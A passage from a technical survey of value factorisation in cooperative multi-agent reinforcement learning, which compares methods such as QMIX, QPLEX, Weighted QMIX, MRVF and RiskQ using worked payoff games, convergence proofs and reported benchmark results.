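summed over joint actions, where π is the behaviour policy. For two agents that explore independently, the best additive fit is again the row mean plus the column mean minus the overall mean, but the means now reflect how often the agents play each action. VDN therefore ranks actions exactly as an averaging independent learner does, and the threshold of 3/8 applies to it unchanged.

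Monotonic mixing does not have to follow these averages, but its fit also depends on the data. On uniform data, as shown earlier, the best monotonic fit to the 8/−12 game ranks A first. If both agents instead favour B and explore with ε = 0.1, the average squared error is 8.68 for the best fit that ranks A first and 0.44 for the best fit that ranks it last. The agents now play (A,A) so rarely that a wrong estimate of its payoff adds almost nothing to the average error, while a monotonic fit that ranks A first has to misestimate (B,B), which makes up 87% of the data.

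Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) prove in *MAVEN* that, for any number of agents with at least three actions each, there are payoff tables in which QMIX learns an inferior joint action under uniform exploration, and with high probability under ε-greedy exploration too. In their two-agent example, the reward is 10.4 at (A,A), 0 at (A,B) and (B,A), and 10 everywhere else. On uniform data, the best monotonic fit has a squared error of 66.8 if both agents rank C first and 120 if both rank A first, so QMIX chooses (C,C). This loses only 0.4, but the construction shows that sampling every joint action equally often doesn't prevent the failure.

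They also criticise ε-greedy exploration because each agent deviates independently, one step at a time. In their method, the agents share a random variable, which a separate policy selects at the start of each episode. The variable changes every agent's utilities until the episode ends, and an extra training term rewards behaviour that differs recognisably between its values. In the 8/−12 game, this could help if both agents favoured A under some value of the variable, because each would then meet a partner that plays A far more than 3/8 of the time.

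### Reweighting the fit or changing the data

Weighted QMIX leaves exploration unchanged but multiplies the squared error of each joint action in the loss by a weight. In the version that Tao and colleagues describe, the weight is 1 for the current greedy joint action and for any joint action that has a higher value in the method's unrestricted estimate, and a smaller α for all others. If the agents favour (B,B) in the 8/−12 game and the unrestricted estimate is accurate, then (A,A) and (B,B) get weight 1 and the other seven cells get α. Another version uses weight 1 wherever Q_tot is below its target and α wherever it is above, which resembles the two learning rates of hysteretic Q-learning. This version has a similar weakness, since a lucky reward also looks like an underestimate.

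*Weighted QMIX* proves its guarantee for an idealised weighting that gives weight 1 to the best joint action and α to all others. For any payoffs, the best monotonic fit has its maximum at that action if α is small enough. In the 8/−12 game with its prize lowered to 6, ranking A last fits better under equal weights on uniform data, as shown earlier. When the other eight cells are weighted by α, with α at least 1/8, the error is 1296α/(1 + 4α) for ranking A last and 288α for ranking it first. Ranking A first is therefore the best fit once α is below 0.875.

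The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state, that the fit is exact and that the data cover all joint actions equally. It also requires knowing which joint action is best, which the practical versions learn to estimate. Uneven data require a much smaller α. In the original game, with both agents favouring B and ε = 0.1, even the idealised weighting ranks A first only if α is below about 0.017. Weighted QMIX can also settle on an inferior joint action when its weights depend on its own current choice (see the next section).

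*UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) changes the data by training on several related tasks at once. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, and each set of weights defines a task. The agents learn values for many tasks together and explore by acting greedily for tasks close to the real one. In the 8/−12 game, one feature could mark that both agents play A, with a weight of 8, and another that exactly one does, with a weight of −12. Lowering the penalty to c reduces the threshold to c/(8 + 2c), which is below 1/3 whenever c is less than 8, so averaging learners can solve a version with a penalty of 6 from uniform data. They then play A most of the time, which produces data that favour A at the original penalty too. The method works only if the reward splits into suitable features and some related tasks are easier than the real one.

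Hu and colleagues question whether special exploration is necessary. Their unrestricted mixer found the best joint action with ordinary ε-greedy exploration, though it failed with uniformly random exploration, as QMIX did. An unrestricted mixer can give (A,A) a high value without raising the value of (A,B), so the frequent penalties need not lower its estimate for (A,A). But the agents must still sample (A,A) often enough for the mixer to learn its value, and the stability proof considers only solutions that already fit every payoff.

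### Predators that run from their prey

Son and colleagues tested the effect in a longer task, the version of predator and prey described in the background section. Two predators hunted one prey on a 5 × 5 grid, or four predators hunted two prey on a 7 × 7 grid. Each predator saw the 5 × 5 area around it, the prey moved at random, and an episode lasted 100 steps. A joint catch earned a reward of 1, and a lone catch incurred a penalty P of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5.

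A single encounter works like the 8/−12 game. If a catch earns 1, a failed attempt loses P, and a predator's partner joins the catch with probability p, then closing in earns p − P(1 − p) on average and staying away earns −Pp. Closing in is better when p exceeds P/(1 + 2P), which is 25%, 33.3% and 37.5% for penalties of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The 8/−12 game also has a threshold of 37.5%, because its penalty is 1.5 times its prize.

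With a penalty of P = 0.5, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all learned to catch the prey, though VDN and QMIX took longer than QTRAN. With two predators and higher penalties, VDN and QMIX cooperated only a little and mostly tried to avoid the penalty. With four predators and a penalty of 1.0 or 1.5, they did not cooperate, and their predators learned to run away from the prey.

QTRAN, VDN and QMIX all used the same exploration schedule, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first 3 million of 10 million steps, yet QTRAN's predators kept hunting in most settings. The early, mostly random data must have contained enough joint catches for a method that values joint actions separately to learn from. This suggests that the main obstacle for VDN and QMIX was how they fit the data rather than a lack of good examples, although each method's behaviour later shaped its own data. With four predators and P = 1.5,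 however, QTRAN's basic version never reached a positive reward, and only QTRAN-alt, which has the tighter bound, kept improving.

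## Whether training reaches the best joint action

A model that can rank A first for both agents in the 8/−12 game may still learn to rank B first. Training adjusts the utilities in small steps, usually on data from the agents' current choices, so the result can depend on where the agents started.

### Repeated fitting with a sum

*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified form of Q-learning called fitted Q-iteration. Each iteration uses the current Q_tot to compute the Q-learning target for every experience in a fixed dataset. It then replaces Q_tot with the function that fits these targets best among those the mixer can express.

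For additive mixing they solve the fitting step exactly, assuming that the agents explored independently and that each agent's observation reveals the state. Agent i's new utility for an action is

(average target when agent i takes that action) − ((n − 1)/n) × (average target overall),

plus a shift that cancels across agents. For two agents, the sum is the row mean plus the column mean minus the overall mean, as in earlier sections. Wang and colleagues compare this with difference rewards, which credit an agent with the gap between the team's result and what the team would expect if the agent had behaved as usual. The factor (n − 1)/n ensures that the credits add up to the whole. If every joint action has a target of 1, each agent's share is 1/n, whereas a plain difference reward would be 0.

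Repeating this step can make the values grow without limit. Wang and colleagues prove this for a game with two agents, two actions and two states, using uniformly random data and any discount factor γ above 4/5. The following game has the same threshold. In the open state, (X,X) pays 1, (X,Y) and (Y,X) pay nothing, and the state stays open after all three. (Y,Y) pays nothing and closes the state for good, after which no action pays. If V is the current value of the open state, the four targets are 1 + γV, γV, γV and 0, and the best sum has its maximum at (X,X), where it equals

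0.75 + 1.25γV.

A sum cannot lower one corner of the table alone, so the fit raises the opposite corner to compensate. With γ = 0.9, each round multiplies the old estimate by 1.125 and adds 0.75. The true value is 10, but an estimate that starts at 0 passes 10 in the ninth round and reaches about 2,160 after fifty. The agents correctly choose (X,X) throughout, but at earlier states the inflated value would make the route to this game look far too attractive.

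Data from nearly greedy play prevent this divergence. If each agent plays X with probability p, the update becomes p(2 − p) + γ(1 + (1 − p)²)V. With ε = 0.1, p is 0.95, the multiplier on V drops to 0.902, and the estimate settles at 10.2. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, when ε is small enough, additive fitting has at least one fixed point at which the greedy agents play optimally, but the agents may not reach it. In the 8/−12 game with ε = 0.1, a sum fitted to play around (A,A) keeps ranking A first, while one fitted to play around (B,B) keeps ranking A last.

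### When the model can fit every target

Wang and colleagues also prove that the algorithm converges to the optimal value function from any starting point if the model can represent every function that meets the IGM condition. Any table of targets has a best joint action, and the agents' utilities can rank each agent's part of it first, so the model can fit every target exactly. Each round is then ordinary value iteration, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the initial error remains after fifty rounds.

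The proof relies on several strong assumptions. Each agent's observation must identify the state, although observations may be noisy and differ between agents. This excludes the coin game and every other task in which a teammate knows something the agent does not. Wang and colleagues adopt the assumption because no algorithm can have such a guarantee for general tasks with private observations and no time limit. They argue that it roughly fits StarCraft, where units can see most of the battle. The data must also include every joint action. Finally, the proof needs either a single best joint action or the subset version of the condition, because Fu and colleagues showed that no model satisfying the equality version can fit tied best joint actions exactly.

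To test the theory, Wang and colleagues added the true state to every unit's observation on nine StarCraft maps. They collected data by training a VDN team, then trained new VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX teams on the stored data alone. QPLEX and QTRAN learned well, and VDN did poorly. QTRAN had been the worst method in the *QPLEX* comparison, where each method collected its own data. Its success here fits that paper's suggestion that QTRAN's weakness was poor data collection. In Lee and colleagues' offline experiments, sums were more stable than a flexible mixer, which was unstable. Their data came from an expert and so were close to greedy play, for which the theory also predicts that sums can be stable.

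Dou, Kuba and Yang (2022), in *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the games instead of enlarging the model. They define a class of decomposable games, in which value decomposition is valid, and prove that fitted Q-iteration reaches the optimal value function in them. For additive mixing, it is enough that the reward and the transition probabilities are each a sum of one term per agent. Every target is then also such a sum, whatever the current values are, so additive mixing can fit it exactly. The game with the open and closed states does not meet this condition, because the state closes only if both agents play Y.

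### A ridge between two rankings

The convergence proof also assumes that each round finds the best possible fit. But neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any model that represents the full IGM class, gradient descent converges to a suboptimal policy on some tasks from some starting points.

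The 8/−12 game shows how this happens. On uniform data, the smallest total squared error of an IGM-complete model depends on which joint action is greedy:

| Greedy joint action | Smallest total squared error |
|---|---|
| (B,B) | 32 |
| (A,B) | 205.3 |
| (A,A) | 0 |

The error of 32 comes from the earlier compromise, in which (A,A) and (B,B) both score about 4. If (A,B) is greedy, a cell with payoff −12 must have the highest score in the table, which also worsens the fit for (A,A) and the cells with payoff 0. To get from (B,B) to (A,A), one agent has to switch before the other, or both must switch at the same instant, which gives an even higher error. Any continuous path therefore crosses a point where the error is at least 205.3. Gradient descent with small steps on fixed data never increases the error, so a run that ranks B first and has an error below 205 cannot reach (A,A).

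QPLEX did find (A,A) on uniform data in its original test. A model that scores every cell near 0 starts with an error of about 640, well above the ridge, so the early training steps determine which side of the ridge it ends up on.

Ye and colleagues avoid the ridge by having the agents choose in turn during training, each knowing the earlier choices. The best reply to A is worth 8 and the best reply to B is worth 0, so the first agent learns to prefer A. This turns the team's problem into a single-agent one, so single-agent algorithms keep their guarantees. Separate policies are then trained to copy the result. If every agent sees the full state, these policies can match it exactly, because each agent can work out the whole sequence of choices by itself. With private observations, the imitation problems described earlier apply.

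In a test with ten payoff tables, their method solved all ten, while none of VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX and two policy gradient methods solved all ten. On StarCraft it beat MAPPO, a policy gradient method with a central value function, on four of the six maps they highlight, with three runs per method.

### Training as a sequence of greedy joint actions

Tao and colleagues object that Ye and colleagues' analysis overlooks sudden changes in the gradient. Parts of the loss depend on the current greedy joint action and jump when it changes. These include the behaviour policy and the weighting in Weighted QMIX, which gives less weight to joint actions it estimates to be inferior.

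Tao and colleagues therefore model training as a sequence of greedy joint actions. At each step, they construct the loss implied by the current greedy joint action, minimise it, and find the new greedy joint action. The sequence stops at a stable point, a joint action that remains greedy after this step. The point is strongly stable if it remains greedy under every minimiser of the loss, and weakly stable if it does so under only some of them. For monotonic mixers, they assume that training finds the best monotonic fit at each step, which real training may not do.

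They give an example in which the best joint action is not stable under Weighted QMIX, whatever its weight α for inferior joint actions. Two actions per agent are enough to see why:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 |
| **B** | 3 | 3 |

Suppose (A,A) is greedy and the data are uniform. Weighted QMIX gives (A,A) weight 1 and the other cells weight α. If agent 1 ranks A first, the monotonic mixer has to score (A,B) at least as high as (B,B). Their payoffs are 0 and 3, so the best fit scores both at 1.5, with a weighted error of 4.5α. If agent 1 ranks B first, the mixer only has to score (B,A) at least as high as (A,A), and the error is α/(1 + α). The second error is smaller for every α, so agent 1 switches to B and the team earns 3.

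Q_tot still has a maximum at (A,A), consistent with the idealised guarantee for Weighted QMIX. But (B,A) has the same score, and the agents choose (B,A) when each maximises its own utility. This satisfies the subset version of the IGM condition but not the equality version. If α is below 1/9, the next fit moves the agents back to (A,A), and they alternate indefinitely. The example also depends on the data. If the agents explore independently around (A,A) with ε = 0.1, they rarely play (B,B), and A keeps the highest utility.

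ResQ, another extension of QMIX, adds a correction to a monotonic mixer. The correction can only lower values, and the method switches it off at the current greedy joint action. Tao and colleagues prove that no inferior joint action is stable under ResQ. If an inferior joint action stayed greedy, the model could not assign any joint action a value above the greedy one's payoff. It therefore could not fit the payoff of the best joint action, even though ResQ can fit every payoff exactly.

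The best joint action, however, is only weakly stable. Tao and colleagues show this with their version of the 8/−12 game, in which the payoff is 3 at (B,B) and 5 at (C,C). Suppose (A,A) is the greedy joint action, and the monotonic part is 9 at (B,C) and 8 everywhere else. The correction can then lower every cell except (A,A) to its true payoff, so the loss is zero. But the agents act on the monotonic part, so they switch to (B,C) and get a payoff of 0. A solution that keeps (A,A) has no lower loss, so the loss does not prevent this switch.

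Tao and colleagues construct tables on which QPLEX has three stable points, only one of which is optimal. One of these tables is easy for QMIX. They conclude that a method can guarantee reaching the best joint action from any starting point only if that action is strongly stable and every other joint action is unstable. None of these three methods meets both requirements.

### Removing inferior choices round by round

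Tao and colleagues' method, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), repeats the factorisation to remove inferior joint actions. It trains a separate network to estimate the value of each joint action. In the first round, a monotonic mixer fits these estimates directly. In each later round, the mixer's target for a joint action is its improvement over the previous round's greedy joint action, or zero if it is no better. The agents' utility networks also receive that greedy joint action as input.

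In their version of the 8/−12 game, the rounds go as follows:

| Joint action | Payoff and round 1 target | Round 2 target | Round 3 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| One agent plays A (4 cells) | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| (B,B) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (C,C) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (B,C) and (C,B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Greedy choice** | (C,C) | (A,A) | any |

In round 1, the best monotonic fit on uniform data ranks C first. Its average squared error is 36.2, compared with 45.6 for the best fit that ranks A first. Round 2 subtracts 5 from the payoffs and sets negative results to zero, which removes both the penalties around (A,A) and the other positive payoffs. A monotonic mixer can fit the resulting table exactly, and the agents choose (A,A). Nothing improves on (A,A), so the round 3 targets are all zero and the agents could choose anything. The algorithm therefore stops when a round's choice has no higher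 estimated value than the previous one, and plays the previous choice.

The method depends on a theorem that the joint action selected by the best monotonic fit never has the lowest target, provided that exploration is rare enough and the whole team explores together. Each round's choice must then be better than the last until the method finds the best joint action. With independent exploration, a better joint action that requires several agents to switch might appear too rarely for the proof to work. The theorem also assumes accurate value estimates. The method could in principle need as many rounds as there are joint actions, but Tao and colleagues use three.

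MRVF was tested on randomly generated risk-reward games, in which the agents earn a positive reward only if they all choose matching actions and are otherwise penalised. With three agents and five actions each, only 5 of the 125 joint actions are rewarded. MRVF found the best of these every time, QMIX got close to the smallest positive reward, and QTRAN and Weighted QMIX did moderately well. With five agents, MRVF usually found the best joint action, while the other methods rarely earned a positive reward. When each of the five agents had eight actions, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions were rewarded, and MRVF no longer found the best one reliably, but it did better than the other methods.

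In a predator-prey task, eight predators receive a reward of 10 for each prey that at least two of them capture together, and a penalty when one tries alone. With no penalty, every method did well. With penalties of 2 and 5, most methods learned not to attempt captures and scored about 0. Weighted QMIX did adequately at 2 but not at 5, ResQ's results fluctuated, and MRVF did best at both. As the penalty rose, the share of decisions that MRVF took from its second round grew from 30% to almost 50%.

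QMIX's failure in this task was partly due to too little exploration. It learned to capture prey at a penalty of 2 when Tao and colleagues kept exploration fully random or reduced it over a million steps instead of 50,000, but it still failed at a penalty of 5. For one pair of predators with six actions each, the best monotonic fit on uniform data ranks capturing first at both penalties. Its squared error is 28.6 against 130.9 for the competing fit at a penalty of 2, but 178.6 against 204.5 at a penalty of 5. This calculation is only a rough guide because the full task has eight predators and many steps, but it suggests that training can miss the better fit even when the monotonic mixer can express it.

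On StarCraft, MRVF was among the best methods in six scenarios, NA²Q, another monotonic method, in four, and QMIX and ResQ in three each. On SMACv2, its return was only slightly higher than QMIX's, and its win rate was about the same. Tao and colleagues attribute the small gap to nearly monotonic rewards.

MRVF is not strictly comparable with QMIX, because its agents must exchange tentative choices before they act and its stopping rule uses a network that needs every agent's history, so execution is no longer fully decentralised. Tao and colleagues describe the method as a form of multi-round communication and attribute its small gains from extra rounds on StarCraft to the information agents receive about their teammates' intentions. The communication does not explain why the first round fails on highly non-monotonic payoffs, and a version with several rounds but without the subtraction did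 worse on those tasks.

### A mixer with no constraint

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu and colleagues take the opposite approach, removing the limit on QMIX's weights and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. As the second section showed, such a mixer can fit every payoff while the utilities violate the IGM condition. They claim that nearly greedy exploration corrects this by itself, because such solutions are unstable.

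The unconstrained mixer was trained on two payoff tables with ε-greedy exploration. Game A is the 8/−12 game with a prize of 12 instead of 8. Game B pays 12 at (A,A), 10 in every cell where at least one agent plays C, and 0 elsewhere. In both games, the unconstrained mixer learned every payoff correctly and both agents ranked A first. QMIX chose B or C in Game A and (C,C) in Game B.

QPLEX and QTRAN also ranked A first for both agents in both games, although QPLEX's estimates were far off in cells that greedy agents rarely visit. In Game A, it estimated the value of (B,B) as −44.4, but the payoff is 0. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure to represent the payoffs, but the agents still played the best joint action. The small games therefore show an advantage over QMIX but not over methods that build in or encourage the condition.

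The larger experiments changed the training targets and rewards as well as the mixer. Without the IGM condition, the agents' greedy actions need not maximise Q_tot, so they can't be relied on to give the maximum in the training target. Hu and colleagues instead used SARSA-style targets, which take the value of the joint action that the agents actually chose next, and averaged targets computed over different numbers of steps. They also added a curiosity reward called random network distillation. One network learns to predict the outputs of a fixed, random network, and the agents earn a bonus in states where the prediction is poor, which tend to be unfamiliar.

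With these additions, the unconstrained mixer outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs per method. On two other StarCraft maps, it learned more slowly than QMIX but reached about the same final performance. The football results improved slowly at first and then sharply, which Hu and colleagues interpret as an escape from unstable solutions. A team that rarely scores until it discovers how to reach the goal would also produce a similar curve.

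Without the new targets and curiosity, the unconstrained mixer did very poorly on the hardest of the three main StarCraft maps, and decaying exploration over ten times as many steps did not help. Adding the same two components to standard QMIX gave no consistent benefit. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' result for QMIX without its constraint. These results support the combination of an unconstrained mixer, new targets and curiosity, but they do not show that an unconstrained mixer recovers IGM by itself.

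### Checking the instability theorem

Hu and colleagues support their claim with a theorem about one-step games with a single best joint action. They write the loss as

L(q) = Σ μ(a) (y(a) − Q_tot(a))²,

where q is the list of all utilities, y(a) is the payoff of joint action a, and μ(a) is the probability that the agents choose it. Because μ has to be differentiable, they replace ε-greedy choice with a softmax rule, under which actions with higher utilities are more likely and a low temperature τ makes the choice almost greedy. Training follows the downhill gradient of L.

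The theorem concerns points where Q_tot matches every payoff but the greedy joint action g is not the best one, u*. According to the theorem, such a point is a saddle, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some direction. The curvature is approximately −(2/τ)[y(u*) − y(g)] in the direction that raises one agent's utility for its part of u* and lowers its utility for its current choice.

This cannot be right. Every term of L is a probability multiplied by a square, so L is never negative, and at these points it is exactly zero. They are therefore global minima, and no direction leads downhill from a global minimum. Differentiating L twice confirms this. Any term containing a derivative of μ also contains the factor y − Q_tot, which is zero here. The curvature in a direction v is therefore

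2 Σ μ(a) (∇Q_tot(a) · v)²,

where ∇Q_tot(a) is the gradient of Q_tot(a) with respect to the utilities. This is a sum of squares and cannot be negative.

The appendix does not resolve the problem. For points that satisfy the IGM condition, its proof obtains a curvature of 2(∇Q_tot · v)², which is also a square, and the same calculation applies to points that violate the condition. For the violating points, the appendix presents the negative formula as the result of a second-order expansion without showing the steps.

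The proof's second gap is its assumption that if g is not the best joint action, some agent can improve the payoff by switching alone to its part of u*. This fails in Hu and colleagues' Game A, where an agent that switches from B to A while its partner plays B lowers the payoff from 0 to −12. (B,B) is a Nash equilibrium, and because the last step of the proof uses the payoff after one agent switches, it would give (B,B) positive curvature.

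Real training would not leave such a point either. In the second section's example, both agents rank C first, yet the mixer matches every payoff. Every sampled joint action, including those from exploration, then has zero error, so no update changes the network and the agents keep choosing C.

A correct explanation of the results would have to cover training before the fit becomes exact. The data probably matter at that stage, since the unconstrained mixer failed with uniformly random exploration. On fixed data, the two rankings give the same loss, because reversing the sign of every utility and having the mixer reverse it back moves A from first to last without changing any of the values. Near-greedy data could break this symmetry, but neither the theorem nor the experiments explain why this would favour A.

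### Why one model gets stuck and another does not

Tao and colleagues find that QPLEX can get stuck at inferior joint actions, while Hu and colleagues find that an unconstrained mixer escapes them. A difference between the models could explain this. In QPLEX, if agent 1 ranks A above B while agent 2 still favours B, the model must score (A,B) highest, which creates the ridge in the 8/−12 game. With an unconstrained mixer, the agents' rankings can change without changing the joint scores, so there is no such ridge. For the same reason, nothing in the loss pushes the agents towards A once the fit is exact.

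The studies also differ in other ways:

| | Tao and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | uniform data in the QPLEX analysis; ε from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps in the experiments | ε-greedy in the small games; a curiosity reward added in the larger tasks |
| Training targets | one step ahead | SARSA-style, averaged over several numbers of steps |
| Small games | best payoff 8 with rivals of 3 and 5; random games with up to 32,768 joint actions | best payoff 12 with rivals of 0 or 10; nine joint actions |
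| QPLEX in small games | several stable points, some inferior | best joint action in both games |

The training targets cannot explain the difference in the small games, because the target in a one-step game is the payoff. They may matter on StarCraft, where the two groups disagree about multi-step targets. Tao and colleagues report that averaging targets computed over different numbers of steps was catastrophic on the map where five Marines face six and gave no measurable gain on other maps. Hu and colleagues' method used such targets on the same map and eventually matched QMIX.

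A method with several stable points can still reach the best one from a favourable start, so the last row of the table is not a contradiction. Nearly random exploration early in training gives every cell some influence while the errors are still large enough to change the agents' rankings. Hu and colleagues did not report how often each method succeeded from different starting points, and neither group tested the other's method. Running the unconstrained mixer many times on Tao and colleagues' risk-reward games, with and without the curiosity reward, would show whether it escapes inferior joint actions or only had favourable starts on two small tables.

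## When agents maximise something other than expected return

The sections so far ranked joint actions by expected return, but a team can have reasons to rank them differently. Suppose that (A,A) in the 8/−12 game pays 20 or −4 with equal probability and the other payoffs stay the same. The mean for (A,A) is still 8, the highest in the table. A cautious team might score each joint action by the average of its worst half of outcomes. (A,A) then scores −4, the four penalty cells score −12, and the four cells without A are best, with a score of 0.

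Each criterion has utilities that satisfy the IGM condition. Both agents rank A first for the mean, but for the cautious score they rank B and C equal first and A last, and their greedy actions combine to give exactly the four best cells. No single set of utilities works for both criteria, so a team that satisfies the IGM condition for expected return can still fail it for another measure.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

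Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of the return, Z(h, a), whose mean is the ordinary value Q(h, a). The agents usually still act on the mean. Sun and colleagues treat learning the distribution as an extra training task that helps the network learn useful features, after which the agents can use the mean alone.

They state a distributional version of the condition:

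argmax_a E[Z_jt(h, a)] = ( argmax_{a_1} E[Z_1(h_1, a_1)], …, argmax_{a_n} E[Z_n(h_n, a_n)] ).

Since E[Z] is Q, this condition is equivalent to the original. Agents choose actions by the same rule, but the mixer combines distributions instead of single numbers.

The obvious way to combine agents' random returns is to pass them through an existing mixer. This works for a sum, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. It can fail for a monotonic mixer, even with one agent. Suppose one action returns 2 for certain and another returns 0 or 3 with equal probability, a mean of 1.5. An agent comparing means prefers the certain 2. If the mixer is the exponential function, the certain action's mean becomes e² = 7.39, while the risky one's becomes (1 + e³)/2 = 10.54. The order of the means reverses because the exponential stretches high outcomes more than low ones.

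Sun and colleagues' framework, DFAC, avoids this by splitting the joint distribution into a mean and a shape:

Z_jt = f(Q_1, …, Q_n) + Σ (Z_i − Q_i).

The mixer f takes only the agents' means as input, and the second part, which carries the randomness, has a mean of zero. In the example, the certain action still gets 7.39 and the risky one gets e^1.5 = 4.48 plus or minus 1.5, which averages 4.48, so their order is unchanged. Any mixer that satisfies the IGM condition for ordinary values therefore satisfies the distributional condition too. The distributional form of a mixer also has the same limits as the original. In a noisy version of the 8/−12 game in which (B,B) and (C,C) give a reward of 6 on average, VDN, QMIX and their DFAC variants all earned 6, while QPLEX and its main variant earned 8.

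Adding the agents' random parts requires an assumption about how they vary together. The main DFAC variants add quantiles at the same level, so the joint median is the sum of the agents' medians. This assumes that the agents' returns always rise and fall together. If two agents each return 0 or 10 with equal probability, the joint return is 0 or 20, whereas independent returns would give 10 half the time. The mean is 10 either way, so the assumption does not affect the agents' choices here.

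On the five hardest standard StarCraft maps, the following are averages of the median win rates that Sun and colleagues report:

| Method | Learning the mean only | Learning the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 37% | 49% |
| VDN | 65% | 92% |
| QMIX | 59% | 82% |
| QPLEX | 67% | 81% |

Independent learners also gained, so the benefit does not depend on factorisation. The additive mixer did best, although it is the most restricted. But Sun and colleagues tuned only the network sizes. On the map where six Hydralisks face eight Zealots, their distributional version of QMIX won 49% of battles, well below what ordinary QMIX reached in the tuning study described earlier.

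In QR-MIX, Hu and colleagues model only the joint return as a distribution and leave each agent with ordinary utilities. Their condition requires the agents' greedy actions to maximise E[Z_tot], so it too keeps the mean as the criterion. They replace QMIX's non-negative weights with a penalty that applies whenever raising a utility would lower E[Z_tot]. Like QTRAN's losses, this only encourages the condition. In the 8/−12 game with the prize raised to 12, QR-MIX valued (A,A) at 11.9 and both agents ranked A first. With that ranking, a monotonic mixer would value (A,B) at least as highly as (B,B), but QR-MIX valued them at −11.5 and −2.5, so the penalty was too weak to enforce monotonicity. A version of QR-MIX with non-negative weights chose the wrong action. On StarCraft, QR-MIX won 91% of battles between mixed teams of 10 and 12 units, compared with QMIX's 69%.

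### Judging returns by their risk

Risk-sensitive agents maximise a measure of risk instead of the mean return. One common measure is value at risk at level α, the α-quantile of the return. At level 0.5 it is the median, defined as the lower outcome when there are two equally likely ones. Another is conditional value at risk, the cautious score in the opening example. Both belong to a family of measures that summarise a distribution by its quantiles.

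Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, state the risk-sensitive IGM condition for any such measure ψ:

argmax_a ψ[Z_jt(h, a)] = ( argmax_{a_1} ψ[Z_1(h_1, a_1)], …, argmax_{a_n} ψ[Z_n(h_n, a_n)] ).

The agents' separate choices must still agree with the joint choice, but both now maximise the risk measure ψ instead of the mean. When ψ is conditional value at risk at level 1, which averages over all outcomes, the condition reduces to the distributional one.

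Even a sum can fail this condition, as an example from Shen and colleagues shows. Each of two agents can take action a, which returns 0.25 or 1, or action b, which returns 0 or 100, all with equal probability. The medians are 0.25 and 0, so both agents choose a. The median of their total return depends on how the two returns vary together:

| Joint action | Sum of the medians | Median of the total, independent returns | Median of the total, perfectly linked returns |
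|---|---|---|---|
| (a,a) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| (a,b) or (b,a) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (b,b) | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the agents' returns are independent, the team should choose (b,b), because at least one agent then gets 100 three times out of four. Shen and colleagues write that the two agents' returns are equal, but their numbers hold only if the returns have the same distribution and vary independently. If the returns always rise and fall together, the team's median return is the sum of the agents' medians, and the agents choose correctly.

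DFAC's split fails for a different reason. Its mixer transforms the agents' mean returns but leaves the spread around them unchanged. Suppose a single agent scores actions by their best outcome and can choose between a certain 5 and a gamble that returns 6 or 0 with equal probability. It prefers the gamble, which has a mean of 3. If the mixer is f = 5^Q, where Q is the mean, the certain action has a joint value of 5⁵ = 3,125, while the gamble's best joint outcome is only 5³ + 3 = 128. RMIX, the risk-sensitive variant of QMIX, feeds each agent's conditional value at risk into a monotonic mixer. Its agents maximise the mixer's output, but Shen and colleagues point out that this output is not the risk measure of the team's return.

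RiskQ uses a sum of quantiles. For every level ω, the joint quantile is

θ(h, a, ω) = Σ k_i θ_i(h_i, a_i, ω), with every k_i ≥ 0.

The joint value at risk is then a weighted sum of the agents' values at risk, and it is largest when every agent maximises its own. Conditional value at risk and the other measures in the family are weighted averages over levels, so the same argument applies. The proof requires the weights k_i to be the same for every joint action and every level. A monotonic mixer applied separately at each level also works for value at risk, which depends on a single level, but it fails for averages over levels for the same reason the exponential mixer does.

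*RiskQ* thus meets the condition by treating the agents' returns as perfectly linked, so it may misjudge the team's risk. It also has the same limits as a sum. When payoffs are certain, every quantile equals the payoff, so RiskQ cannot represent the 8/−12 table. Shen and colleagues tried versions that allow monotonic mixing or add a correction term, but these did worse on two StarCraft maps.

*Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the risk-sensitive condition to schedule power among small local grids, on the grounds that risk measures do not add up across agents. It describes the original IGM condition as an assumption that values are additive. That description is too narrow, since QPLEX and QFIX satisfy IGM without additive values.

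Shen and colleagues tested RiskQ on a task in which two agents must reach a goal together without falling off a cliff. Each step subtracts 1 from the return and a fall subtracts 100. RiskQ had the highest return on both grid sizes, ahead of RMIX and another risk-sensitive method, DRIMA. In a car-following game where speeding causes crashes, it was the first method to reach zero crashes. It also did best on three altered versions of a StarCraft battle, including one in which an agent acts at random half the time. Most of these results are average returns or win rates, which show that RiskQ learns well. Only the crash counts directly measure how well it avoids bad outcomes.

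When about half the agents used a different risk measure, performance fell sharply. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence for the condition. The result shows that teammates need a common criterion, but it does not separate the condition's effect from the effects of the method's other features. They also acknowledge that the learning update lacks the property that guarantees convergence in ordinary Q-learning.

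### Agents that act at random by design

Maximum-entropy methods reward a team for keeping its choices varied as well as for earning a high return, which encourages exploration. The optimal joint policy picks each joint action with probability proportional to exp(Q_tot/α), where a higher temperature α makes the choices more even. When agents act independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities. If each agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp(l_i/α), where l_i is its own score for the action, the team's joint probabilities are proportional to exp(Σ l_i/α). The two policies match only if Q_tot equals the sum of the agents' scores, plus a constant that is the same for every joint action.

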